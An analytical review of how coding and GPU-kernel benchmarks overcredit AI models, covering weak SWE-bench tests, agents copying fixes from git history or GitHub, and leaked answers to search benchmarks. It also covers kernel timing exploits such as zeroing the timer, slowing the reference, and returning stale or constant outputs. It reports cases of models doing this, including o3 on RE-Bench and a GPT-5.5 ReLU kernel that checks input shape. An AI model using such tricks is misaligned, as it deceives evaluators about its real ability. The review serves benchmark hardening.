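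Claude Opus 5 now scores 99.4% on the remaining 642 tasks, but that doesn't show that all of its passing patches are correct. Dan and colleagues confirmed that every reference solution passes and every empty patch fails. A weak test suite can meet both conditions and still accept a plausible patch that fixes only part of the problem.

### A comparison of 134 submissions

Rajan asked how many tasks in Verified would accept a wrong patch, and whether real agents benefit from this. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote deliberately wrong patches for 49 tasks, and Rajan ran them through the benchmark's own tests. In the first round, a wrong patch passed in nine tasks. Claude then saw the records of its failures and succeeded in five more tasks over two further rounds, for a total of 14 of 49 (29%). That is close to the 30% that Liu and colleagues found among their training tasks. On R2E-Gym, another collection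 of coding tasks for training, Rajan got usable results for 16 tasks, four of which accepted a wrong patch on a single try.

These counts depend only on test results, so they assume that a patch meant to be wrong is wrong. That usually holds, but *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample from its own work. A model explained in detail the fault it was introducing into the plotting library Matplotlib, then produced the reference solution with only a comment missing.

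To find out whether agents benefit, Rajan compared pass rates on the 14 flagged tasks and the 35 other tasks in each of 134 public submissions to Verified. Each submission is a full set of one agent's patches. On average, the pass rate was 25.64 percentage points higher on the flagged tasks. Comparing only tasks of similar difficulty, as rated by human engineers, reduced the difference to 14.14 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.80 to 16.48.

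That interval is much too narrow. Rajan combined the submissions with a random-effects meta-analysis, a method for pooling separate studies, but all 134 submissions attempted the same 49 tasks. If the 14 flagged tasks happen to be easier than the others, nearly every submission will do better on them, and adding submissions will not average out that difference.

Rajan's interval is too narrow because it treats the 134 submissions as if each had its own fresh tasks. With only 14 and 35 tasks, the difference for a single submission has a standard error of roughly 14 to 16 points. Dividing by √134 reduces this to between 1.2 and 1.4 points, and Rajan's interval implies a standard error of 1.2.

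The number of tasks sets a limit that more submissions cannot remove. If *s* is the standard deviation of the pass rate from task to task, the standard error of the difference between the two group averages is

*s* × √(1/14 + 1/35) = 0.316*s*

A difference of 14.14 points is distinguishable from zero at the 95% level only if *s* is below about 23 points, and *s* is probably higher than that. Aggarwal and Hu found that the top 30 entries solve an average of 31% of overspecified tasks and 88% of the rest. That gap alone produces a standard deviation of 24 points across Verified. If *s* were 30 points, the 95% interval would run from about −4 to 33. This estimate of *s* is rough because it uses a different set of submissions and ignores the matching on difficulty, which would lower *s* somewhat.

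Of the 134 submissions, 123 did better on the flagged tasks, and *I*², the usual measure of disagreement between studies, was zero. Rajan concludes that the effect doesn't depend on which models one includes. But because the submissions attempted the same tasks, they would also agree if the flagged tasks just happened to be easier. Repeatedly resampling the tasks, as Aggarwal and Hu did in their regrading for this reason, would give a sounder confidence interval.

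The sample also covers only two of Verified's 12 projects, Django and the astronomy library Astropy. Eight of the flagged tasks are from Django and six from Astropy. Test quality differs widely between projects, so a rate from two of them can't represent the whole benchmark. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests, at least one previously passing patch failed on 82% of Astropy tasks, 44% of Django tasks and 28% of tasks from the machine-learning library scikit-learn. If Astropy tasks are overrepresented among the flagged ones, the comparison may also partly reflect differences between the projects.

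Even a precise difference would not show that weak tests caused it, because Rajan observed which tasks had weak tests but did not change any tests. Adjusting for difficulty removed 45% of the original gap. A finer adjustment might remove more, because the difficulty ratings are engineers' estimates of how long a fix would take, grouped into a few broad bands.

Overspecified tests could also explain the gap, since they would lower scores in the group of 35. Within each of Aggarwal and Hu's difficulty bands, top entries solve overspecified tasks about 52 points less often than other tasks. At their flag rates for Django (20%) and Astropy (27%), at least ten of Rajan's 49 tasks would be overspecified. If all ten were in the group of 35, they would lower its average by 10/35 × 52, or about 15 points. That could account for the whole gap even if every pass were deserved. Such an uneven split is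 unlikely, because a test suite can be too strict about one detail and fail to check another, but a milder imbalance could still explain part of the gap.

Another weakness in the comparison could make the measured gap smaller than the true effect. Rajan calls the 35 tasks robust, but this means only that one model failed to get a wrong patch past the tests in three rounds. The rates for Django and Astropy above suggest that some of these tasks accept wrong patches too. Weak tests can only add passes, so Rajan is probably right about the direction of the effect, but the data are weak evidence of its size.

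### Regrading patches that passed

Better evidence would come from grading the passing patches with an oracle and comparing the share that are wrong on the 14 flagged tasks with the share on the other 35. If wrong patches explain the gap, it should mostly disappear when they no longer count as passes.

The oracle would need a strict standard of evidence. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), an audit of the SWE-Gym training tasks, counts a suspected grading error only after reproducing it on a concrete patch. If a test seems too strict, the auditors must write an alternative fix and show that the test rejects it. If a test seems too weak, they must find a counterexample showing that a patch it accepts is wrong. They must still judge whether the alternative fix is reasonable.

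Yu and colleagues regraded passing patches across all of Verified, though without Rajan's grouping. GPT-5 first wrote tests for the parts of the code that each fix affects. It then wrote plausible but incorrect patches that still passed those tests, and more tests to catch them. Of 11,041 patches from the top 30 leaderboard entries that had passed the original tests, 2,184 (19.78%) failed the stronger ones. Rajan gives the figure as 19.71%. The leading entry's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

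This is only partial evidence that a fifth of the passes were undeserved, because a new test can also reject a correct patch. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and corrected those for 53 tasks, where the tests depended on details of the reference solution. Excluding those 53 tasks still leaves 1,683 rejected patches. They also examined 100 rejected patches by hand and classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes. However, all of their categories were kinds of error, so we can't tell from this how many of the 100 were correct.

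Yu and colleagues' main example is a Django task about passing a database password to another program. The reference solution converts the password to text first, but 25 agent patches did not, so they fail if the password is a number. The task description, as they summarize it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, so a reviewer could reasonably call this either a bug or a case outside the task.

Human reviewers have also had difficulty judging whether patches are correct. Wu and colleagues summarize an earlier study, PatchDiff, which examined 877 patches from three agents. All the patches had passed on Verified. When the researchers ran all the developers' tests instead of only the selected ones, 68 patches (7.8%) failed. In generated tests, 260 patches behaved differently from the reference solution. The researchers inspected 77 of these and judged 22 wrong and four correct, but could not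 decide on the other 51.

The 7.8% is close to the 7.6% that Yao and colleagues found on Verified, although the agents and methods were different. Both are well below the 20% from SWE-ABS. The true share for these agents may lie in between, because the lower figures leave out wrong patches that nobody exposed and the 20% probably includes some correct patches.

The results from SWE-ABS also show whether undeserved passes become more common as models improve. Yu and colleagues regraded 29 models that worked only through a command line. A selection gives the range:

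| Model | Original score | Score with stronger tests | Share of passes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 58.0% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.8% | 45.8% | 29% |
| o3 | 58.4% | 43.8% | 25% |
| GPT-5 nano | 34.8% | 22.8% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 16.8% | 28% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.0% | 5.6% | 30% |

The original scores differ by a factor of nine, but the models all lose between about a fifth and a third of their passes, with the best models losing a slightly smaller share. Weak tests therefore inflate all of these scores by a broadly similar proportion. The share of false positives also stayed flat in Zhang's MBPP runs.

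## Benchmark environments that contain the answer

In benchmarks like SWE-bench, the original fix for each task is already public, and in many set-ups the agent can find it and copy it. This flaw adds almost nothing to some models' scores and more than 20 points to others. Weak tests, by contrast, inflated the SWE-bench scores of strong and weak models by similar proportions.

An agent can find the answer in the project's own history, which most projects keep with git, a tool that stores each saved version as a *commit*. The harness resets the files to the version before the fix, but SWE-bench's original images (the packaged environments in which agents work) still contained later commits. An agent can also find the original pull request on the open web, usually on the code-hosting site GitHub. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models also recovered the missing code from leftover build files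 and duplicate source folders.

A copied fix is usually correct, so stronger tests would accept it too. The error is crediting the agent with solving the problem, which is different from the false positives discussed so far. NIST, the US standards agency, argues that the validity of a measurement depends on the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model meant to cheat. A suitable oracle is therefore a second run in an environment that does not contain the answer.

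### Cursor's sealed harness

Cursor, which sells an AI code editor and a coding model called Composer, made this comparison. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that the company first had an AI agent audit 731 attempts by Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. The auditor saw each task and the full record of Opus's actions, but not whether the attempt had passed. It judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved the fix. In 57% of all attempts, Opus found the fix on the web and copied it almost word for word, and in 9% it took the fix from the git history.

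Sometimes an agent searched for an existing fix after seeing evidence of one. In a task about the data tool jq, the installed copy was newer than the fix, so the agent could not reproduce the bug. It inferred that someone had already fixed the bug and began searching for the solution.

Cursor then reran the benchmark in a sealed harness, which replaces the git history with a single starting commit and restores the original only for scoring. The harness also blocks network access except to approved sites that distribute software packages.

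| Model | Standard harness | Sealed harness | Gap on SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | not given | not given | under 1 point |
| Opus 4.8 (max effort) | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 points |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 points |

The share of passes that used a retrieved fix is much larger than the drop in score under the sealed harness. If the audited attempts were one run through Pro's 731 tasks, Opus 4.8 passed about 637 tasks and retrieved the fix for about 401 of them. It passed about 103 fewer tasks in the sealed harness, so it could apparently solve around three-quarters of the retrieved tasks without retrieving the fix. Disqualifying every retrieved pass would have given it a score of 32%, compared with the 73% it reached in the sealed harness.

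While revising SWE-bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model, which they do not name, had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of those tasks but failed the other 114.

### Effects on rankings

Cursor also tested 18 combinations of model and effort setting on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark that covers several programming languages. The table shows how many points each combination lost in the sealed harness.

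| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra high | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | – | – | 0.9 | – | 0.3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 8.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | – | – | 3.5 | 3.8 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 1.1 | 2.6 | 3.4 | – |

Composer 2.5, which has only one setting in the comparison, lost 7.5 points.

At every effort level tested for both, Opus 4.8 lost more than Opus 4.7, and Opus 4.7 lost more than Opus 4.6. About three-fifths of Opus 4.8's apparent improvement over Opus 4.6 at maximum effort disappeared when neither model could look up the answer, as its lead shrank from 14.8 points to 6.0.

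Sorting the 18 combinations by sealed score changes their order:

| Model and effort | Standard | Sealed | Standard rank | Sealed rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Opus 4.8 (low) | 79.5% | 74.4% | 8 | 14 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 9 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 (extra high) | 79.0% | 75.2% | 10 | 11 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 15 | 8 |

The exact order of the middle ranks means little, because the sealed scores from 8th to 15th place span less than two points and Jain gives no confidence intervals. But Composer fell from the middle to last place, and Opus 4.6 rose past several systems that had outscored it. Both changes illustrate NIST's warning that loopholes penalize models that keep to the intent of the task.

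Superconductor, a company that ranks coding agents, saw similar changes after it blocked access to solutions in git. Grok 4.5 at its extra-high setting fell from first place to eighth, and Composer 2.5 fell from eighth to 16th.

A leak can also produce a false record. The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1, a family of open models with up to 40 billion parameters, initially claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified, half a point above the 80.9% that OpenAI gave as the best score in early 2026. According to a technical review titled *IQuest-Coder-V1*, the developers had used outdated images that let the model read future commits. They repeated the evaluation in the official environment and published a corrected score of 76.2%, a drop equal to 26 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

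SWE-bench's maintainers have removed future history from their images, with further cleaning in early 2026. The fix did not change copies that evaluators had already downloaded, and Jain notes that Cursor's own images predated it. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) cites later reports of the same leak in SWE-bench Pro, Multi-SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. The Center for AI Safety reports in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it found both the git and web routes open and closed them in its own version. It warns that the official images in the evaluation framework it used may still be vulnerable.

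### Objections to the comparison

A sealed harness may also remove legitimate help. Programmers read documentation online and consult old commits to learn why code was written a certain way, and Cursor's harness blocks both. But Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on either benchmark, so this help made little difference to that model. Newer models might use it better. Dan and colleagues' result is harder to explain by the loss of legitimate help, because they first identified copied solutions and then found that a third of those passes failed with GitHub blocked.

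Epoch AI, a research organization that runs SWE-bench Verified, uses a less restrictive setup. It blocks network access but removes only the commits made after the problem report, so an agent can still study older ones.

The gap also depends on the instructions. Jain reports that agents tried to retrieve fixes more often when Cursor told them to work without stopping. Each figure therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt and harness, and could differ with another setup.

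Cursor has a commercial interest in the result because it competes with the companies whose models it tested. It also promotes its own benchmark, CursorBench, which uses private code and would benefit from distrust of public benchmarks. But Cursor's own model had the largest gap on Pro and the lowest sealed score on Multilingual. The audit is the hardest part for outsiders to check, because Jain doesn't say how often the auditing agent was wrong, but the sealed scores don't depend on the agent's judgements.

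Closing these routes doesn't guarantee a valid score, because agents can still reproduce fixes they memorized in training, and some find other ways to pass. When Dan and colleagues blocked network access, some agents that couldn't download a software package made a fake one outside their patch. Their work passed in the environment they had modified but failed when the harness applied the patch to a clean copy.

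### Removing only the future history

Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues at Amazon ran a narrower test of the git route, which they report in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026). They compared SWE-bench Pro's official environments with copies that were identical except that they lacked future commits. Agents had no internet access in either condition, so neither online documentation nor older commits can explain the difference. A selection of the results, each based on five official runs:

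| Model | Official | Future commits removed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 50.2% | 50.1% | 0.1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 53.7% | 50.0% | 3.7 |
| Opus 4.5 | 54.6% | 53.7% | 0.9 |
| Opus 4.6 | 57.5% | 50.6% | 6.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.5% | 55.9% | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 56.6% | 3.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% | 54.5% | −0.5 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 47.4% | 47.7% | −0.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 57.8% | 43.4% | 14.4 |

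Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models appear to improve from version 4.5 to version 4.6 in the official environments. In environments without future commits, Sonnet does not improve and Opus gets worse by about three points.

Like Jain's results, these show that the gap has grown between some successive models, but the two sets of results disagree about where the growth began. Opus 4.6 lost 6.9 points here when only the git route was closed, whereas Cursor found a loss of under one point with both routes closed. The teams used different harnesses and prompts, which could account for the discrepancy, but neither team explains it. Jain's low starting point for the Claude models is therefore uncertain, and so is the steepness of the rise.

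Jain also reports that GPT models do not show the same escalation, and on Multilingual, GPT-5.5 lost slightly less than GPT-5.4 at the same effort. But that compares only two adjacent models, and Gupta and colleagues found that the gap rose from 0.6 points for GPT-5.2 to 3.3 for GPT-5.4.

Gupta and colleagues counted tasks where a successful agent had opened the exact commit containing the fix. These made up 4.7% of tasks for Opus 4.6, which is below its gap, and 5.3% for GPT-5.4, which is above its gap. This direct count can differ from the gap because it misses agents that find the same change in another commit and includes agents that would have solved the task anyway.

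### Answers found by search agents

The same problem affects question-answering benchmarks when agents can search the web. Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI call it *search-time contamination* in *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025). They tested three agents from the search company Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA and GPQA. For about 3% of questions, the agents found a copy of the benchmark, with its answers, on the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, compared it with the leaked one and submitted the leaked one.

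Blocking Hugging Face lowered accuracy on the affected questions by about 15%. NIST's summary doesn't mention that the drop was only on those questions, which makes it sound like a 15% fall in the agents' overall performance. The affected questions were 3% of the total, so even if the 15% means percentage points, the overall score fell by only about half a point. Han and colleagues also tried agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. These agents almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their search tools could not read the site's dataset previews.

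Other websites probably leak answers too. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell when Han and colleagues limited the search to pages from before each benchmark's release. Wang, Zhang and colleagues later tested six public benchmarks in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) and found scores inflated by up to 4%.

Blocking the whole network would be a poor remedy because search is part of these agents' purpose. Search roughly tripled one Perplexity agent's score on Humanity's Last Exam. Limiting search results by date keeps most of the legitimate help, but it depends on the search engine having an accurate publication date for each page.

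### Ability or training

Jain attributes the growing gap to newer, more sophisticated models. But newer models may also have had more reinforcement learning on software tasks. If those training environments leaked answers, training would have rewarded models for retrieving them, which could also produce the trend.

Training can make a model habitually look for later versions of the code. In the run by Liu and colleagues described earlier, a model that rarely did this came to do it in almost every attempt. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes the same tendency in Qwen3-32B during reinforcement learning on uncorrected SWE-bench images. The report counts certain git commands, so its figures include searches that found nothing.

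A model's ability alone doesn't predict how much it gains from the leak. Without future commits, Qwen3-Coder-Next scored about four points below Qwen3.5 27B, but it gained 14 points from the leak while Qwen3.5 27B gained none. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes building about 800,000 software tasks for training and using reinforcement learning in executable environments. This training may explain the difference, although the two models also differ in other ways.

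However, a model needs some skill to benefit from looking up fixes. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes a coding model that tried to retrieve fixes with git even though its environment had blocked such attempts throughout training. When the developers lifted the block, its score fell slightly. They concluded that the model was not good enough at retrieving fixes this way to do better than it did by solving problems normally.

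Effort settings offer another partial test, because they change how much a model can do without changing its training. On Multilingual, Opus 4.8's gap was 5.2 points at low effort, 3.8 at high effort and 9.1 at maximum, so more effort did not always mean more benefit from the leak.

Gupta and colleagues came closest to separating the ability to use leaked fixes from the habit of looking for them when they told four Qwen models to inspect the git history. In the official environments, the score of Qwen3.5 27B, which had gained nothing from the leak without that instruction, rose from 47.4% to 55.5%, and that of Qwen3.6 27B rose from 51.4% to 66.8%. Both models could evidently use the fixes but rarely looked for them unprompted. Some of the gain may come from older commits, since the instruction covered the whole history.

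More capable models do not always retrieve more. Dan and colleagues found that, with the network open, only 32 of 642 attempts by Opus 5 contacted a code-hosting site, and 25 of those downloaded the task's own project. Opus 4.8, an earlier, weaker model, had copied fixes from the web in 57% of Cursor's attempts. The tasks and harnesses differed, so the model may not explain the whole drop, but the drop is hard to reconcile with retrieval simply rising with ability.

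A controlled experiment would train two copies of one model on the same tasks, with future commits available to one copy and removed for the other. At regular intervals, researchers would test both copies in leaky and sealed environments, with and without an instruction to search the history. The sealed score would measure ability, and the difference between the leaky and sealed scores would measure the gain from the leak. Without the instruction, that difference would show how much the model gains by habit, and with the instruction, it would show how much the model could gain if it tried. If the gain without the instruction grew equally in both copies as their sealed scores rose, ability would explain the trend. If it grew only in the copy trained with the leak, rewards for retrieval would explain it.

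## Timing code for GPU kernels

Most of the graders described so far return a pass or a fail, so one mistake adds at most one undeserved pass. A grader that scores speed has no such limit, and if its timing is wrong, a program that does no work can score thousands of times higher than the best legitimate one.

The best-documented cases involve GPU kernels. A *kernel* is a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that performs the same operation on many numbers at once. AI models spend much of their running time in kernels for operations such as matrix multiplication, so faster kernels save money and energy. Several research groups now use language models to write kernels.

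### How KernelBench scores a kernel

Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, introduced what became the standard benchmark for this work. Each of its 250 tasks gives the model some reference code written in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and asks for a faster version with custom kernels. The tasks range from single operations to whole neural networks. The harness compiles the submission, runs it and the reference on five random inputs, and compares the outputs. If they agree within a numerical tolerance, it times both programs over 100 runs and reports

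speedup = average reference time / average submission time

A submission that takes 1 millisecond where the reference takes 2 has a speedup of 2.

To see whether five inputs were enough to check correctness, Ouyang and colleagues tested 100 model-written kernels on 100 inputs each. Fifty kernels passed every time and the other 50 never passed, so the extra inputs changed no verdicts. But the kernels were ordinary outputs from early models. All the inputs also came from the same distribution, so the test could not have exposed a kernel that is correct only for that kind of input.

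### How a false speedup arises

The harness computes a reference answer to check the submission, and that answer can stay in GPU memory afterwards. Memory managers often reuse a freed block for the next request of the same size without clearing it. A kernel that allocates space for its output and writes nothing there may therefore return the reference answer. It then passes the comparison, and it takes almost no time because it has done no work. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2026) cites an earlier survey of benchmarks that flagged this kind of leak in KernelBench.

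The submission can also interfere with the timer, because both run in the same process. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) examines a version of the harness whose timer relies on an ordinary Python function. A submission can replace that function with one that always returns zero, which makes the reported speedup infinite. Every task uses this harness, so the trick works on all of them.

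Since the score is a ratio, slowing down the reference raises it as much as speeding up the submission does. In an automated search for holes in the harness, Zhong and colleagues told a model to cheat on a 3D average pooling task and let it read the scoring code. The model's submission located the reference program in memory and made it do useless work before each timed run, and the harness reported a 93,862-fold speedup.

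Other false speedups exploit the test inputs rather than the timing. One task asks for the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. All of the test inputs lie between 0 and 1, so the correct output always equals the input. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checks for the test input's exact dimensions and, if they match, returns the input unchanged, for a reported speedup of 374. The kernel computes ReLU for inputs of any other size, so testing it with different sizes would not reveal the problem. Zhang and colleagues caught it by testing negative numbers in an input of the original size.

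The harness has to allow small differences between outputs, or it will reject correct kernels that add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different totals. But a tolerance that is too loose lets wrong kernels pass. If the tolerance is 0.01 and every correct output is smaller than that, a kernel that returns only zeros passes. This can happen with softmax, which turns a row of numbers into shares that add up to 1, because the average share in a row of 10,000 entries is 0.0001.

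*The FM Agent* (2025) reports tightening KernelBench's tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001, whereas Zhang and colleagues describe 0.0001 as the default, so published results evidently use different tolerances. Zhang and colleagues chose 0.001 because legitimate kernels that add up a million numbers can fail at 0.0001. Tightening the tolerance to 0.0001 reduced the share of single-operation tasks that GPT-5.5 solved from 99% to 83%, but raised its average speedup from 0.90 to 1.25. The average rose without any kernel becoming faster, because it covers only kernels that pass and the stricter check mostly rejected slow ones, including correct ones.

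### Scores without a maximum

Suppose a model writes 100 kernels that are all 1.2 times as fast as their references, but a bug gives one of them a false score. The damage depends on how the harness combines the scores:

| Summary of the 100 speedups | No false score | One false score of 100 | One false score of 93,862 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.20 | 2.19 | 940 |
| Geometric mean | 1.20 | 1.25 | 1.34 |
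| Median | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Best | 1.20 | 100 | 93,862 |

Ouyang and colleagues summarize results with *fast_p*, the share of tasks with a correct kernel whose speedup exceeds a threshold *p*. This measure is fairly robust to false speedups, since a false speedup of 93,862 counts no more than a true one of 1.3 when *p* is 1. But people who want a fast kernel keep the one with the best score, and selecting that way does nothing to guard against false speedups.

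Repeated attempts make a timing bug more likely to produce the top score, whereas with a pass-or-fail grader they don't change the chance that an accepted answer is correct. If one kernel in 1,000 triggers a bug that gives it a higher score than any correctly timed kernel, the probability that the top score is false after *N* independent attempts is 1 − 0.999^*N*, or about 10% for 100 attempts, 63% for 1,000 and 99% for 5,000.

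In training with GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation limits how strongly a single update can reinforce the bug, but it also shrinks the differences in advantage between correctly scored kernels. Suppose one kernel in a group of eight falsely scores 100 and the others score between 1.0 and 1.4, with an average of 1.2. The falsely scored kernel gets an advantage of about 2.6. The slowest and fastest of the others get −0.38 and −0.37, so the model learns almost nothing about which was faster.

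### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models write kernels for CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU programming platform, then test them and build on the fastest. Sakana claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch. Outside readers soon found that some of the released kernels did not do all the computation they were credited with, and one reported that a kernel claimed to be much faster was slower than the original code. Sakana then admitted that its system had found a memory flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

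*EvoEngineer* (2025) re-evaluated the kernels Sakana had released. The median speedup fell from the 1.13 in Sakana's figures to 0.82, and the number of tasks on which the kernel beat PyTorch fell from 63 to 22. The researchers also rebuilt the system without the flaw, and their version reached a median of 1.10 and beat PyTorch on 49 tasks, so the method worked, but much less well than Sakana had claimed. Even in Sakana's own figures, the median kernel was only 13% faster than PyTorch, so the claims of 10 to 100 times came from the top of the distribution, where false scores are most likely.

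In September 2025, Sakana's researchers published a revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran a new version of their system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13×. After they excluded tasks they considered compromised, the average was 1.49×. Some kernels on the excluded tasks had apparent speedups of 50× to 120×.

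The paper attributes the drop to loopholes, but it uses that term for two different problems. Lange and colleagues excluded 88 tasks, most of them only because a language model judged the reference code to be inefficient. In one such task, the reference multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix (one with zeros everywhere off the diagonal) and spends most of its time multiplying by zero. A correct kernel that skips the zeros was 51 times faster. Ouyang and colleagues had earlier presented a kernel with the same idea as an interesting optimization. Both descriptions are fair. The kernel is faster than the reference, but the speedup mostly reflects the inefficiency of a reference that no competent programmer would have written.

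Lange and colleagues also released robust-kbench, a hardened benchmark that tests each kernel with several input sizes and starting states and measures running time in more than one way. On this benchmark, they report a best speedup of about 2.5x for a single forward operation. Kernels for simple operations often lost their advantage on input sizes the system had not optimized for.

### A reference that runs too slowly

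A slow reference can distort scores more than any cheating does. Since 2020, NVIDIA's GPUs have included circuits for TF32, a mode that multiplies matrices several times faster at slightly reduced precision. PyTorch users can turn it on with one line of code, but the standard KernelBench reference leaves it off, so a kernel that only calls NVIDIA's own library with TF32 enabled appears much faster than the reference.

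Zhang and colleagues turned TF32 on for the reference and also tested each kernel on three further versions of the inputs, scaled up, scaled down and made negative. They gave seven recent models five attempts at each task and kept the fastest correct kernel. GPT-5.5, the best of them, fell from an average speedup of 1.43 to 0.88, which means its kernels were on average slower than PyTorch. Comparing the two changes separately shows where the false credit came from:

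| GPT-5.5's average speedup | Original scoring | Extra inputs only | Faster reference only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 1.37 | 1.17 | – | 0.90 |
| Sequences of operations | 1.67 | – | 0.88 | 0.85 |

For sequences of operations, which often include a matrix multiplication, nearly all of the drop came from the reference. The extra inputs mattered more for single operations, where returning the input or a constant is easiest.

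The figure of 0.88 comes from single answers, with no chance to run the code and improve it, so it does not show that GPT-5.5 cannot write fast kernels. In a separate test with a 16-bit number format, where PyTorch uses the fast circuits by default, GPT-5.5 reached 1.63 on sequences of operations. That gain came from combining several operations into one kernel, which reduces reads and writes to memory.

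Three tasks used operations that produce zero whatever the input. GPT-5.5 returned zeros without doing the computation, for reported speedups of 34x, 71x and 235x. No extra test could reject these kernels, because zero is the right answer, so Zhang and colleagues removed the tasks.

### Visible scoring code on RE-Bench

Speed is also the goal in some tasks that involve much more than one kernel. RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems from the evaluation organization METR, includes one in which an agent must speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model. The score depends on the script's running time, and the result counts only if the trained model's parameters are close to those of a reference model. An agent can get a short running time and pass the parameter check by copying the reference model and skipping the training.

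METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had hacked the scoring in 30.4% of its RE-Bench runs. It did so in almost every run of the fine-tuning task. METR saw far less hacking in its other, broader suite of tasks, and suggested the difference arose because agents on RE-Bench can see the scoring code.

That explanation is plausible, but the two suites differ in other ways, including how openly they reward a better number. Zhong and colleagues' pooling task is a closer comparison because the task stayed the same. The idea of slowing down the reference never came up in 49 attempts without access to the scoring code, but it came up twice when models could read the code. Zhong and colleagues do not report the number of attempts with access, so the two rates cannot be compared exactly. They also note that a model could work out the trick from the speedup formula alone, so hiding the scoring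 code may delay such an exploit without preventing it.

### GSO's capped score and hack detector

GSO (General Software Optimization) measures how well models can speed up real software projects. A submission succeeds if it passes the correctness tests and achieves at least 95% of a human expert's speedup, and any speedup beyond that threshold earns no extra credit.

The benchmark's developers added a detector for hacks that the tests miss. GPT-5 judges each submission several times, using the tests, the expert's solution and written criteria, and the detector takes the majority verdict. It classified 30% of all attempts by recent models as hacks, and 18% of attempts were hacks that also passed the correctness tests. For o3, the share of attempts that were hacks and passed the tests was as high as 30%. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to check whether a list of row numbers was consecutive,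 and its code checked only three of them. The code can return the wrong rows when the numbers in between are out of order, but none of the tests included such a list.

At the 95% threshold, the hack rate fell to between 1% and 5%, which GSO's developers take as a sign that crude tricks seldom reach expert speed. But this rate is a share of all attempted tasks, and a high threshold also excludes most legitimate solutions, so hacks can still make up a large share of successes. If a model succeeds on 20% of tasks, including 3% by hacking, then 15% of its successes are false. Subtracting the hacks moved o3 from second place on the leaderboard to sixth. The hack detector is a language model. The developers checked hundreds of its verdicts by hand while tuning it, but they acknowledge that it is often hard to say what counts as a hack.

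### What newer models do

Newer models still find false speedups without being told to look for them, as GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel shows. Zhang and colleagues tested seven models on 250 tasks. On 35 of those tasks, at least one model's kernel passed on the original inputs but failed on the additional ones. The paper describes reward hacking as frequent, but that count also includes honest mistakes, such as a variance formula that loses accuracy for large numbers.

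Some wrong kernels still passed under the improved scoring. Zhang and colleagues had two language models review the 453 kernels that passed all the tests and still beat PyTorch. Both reviewers flagged six kernels, and a manual check confirmed four of them as hacks. One of the four, by Kimi K2.6, matched predictions with the wrong labels when computing an average error. The average covers about a billion entries and hardly changes when the labels are random, so the kernel passed with a speedup of 8.3. Zhang and colleagues count only kernels that both reviewers flagged, but they mention eight others, flagged by one reviewer, in which the mathematics is wrong but the output happens to fall within the tolerance. Including those eight, at least 12 of the 453 kernels (2.6%) were false positives.

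Agents that make many attempts have more chances to find a bug and keep using it. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) gave GPT-5.2 40 attempts at each of 59 KernelBench tasks and kept the fastest result. In one set-up, the geometric mean speedup fell from 5.34 to 2.85 after filtering out hacks and submissions that only called existing PyTorch functions. Once an agent had found a hack, its later attempts tended to reuse it. GPT-5.2 often passed the correctness check by returning a stored or constant answer, which weaker models rarely managed to do.

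The same study used a GPU's peak calculating speed and memory bandwidth to estimate the shortest time in which any program could do the work, and rejected results more than 10% faster than that. This filter would reject a 93,862x speedup, but it caught few of the hacks, because most were slower than the physical limit. A language model that read the code caught many more. Telling the agent not to cheat did not reliably reduce hacking. With such instructions, GPT-5-mini produced fewer hacks in two set-ups and more in the other two, in one case rising from 50 to 95.

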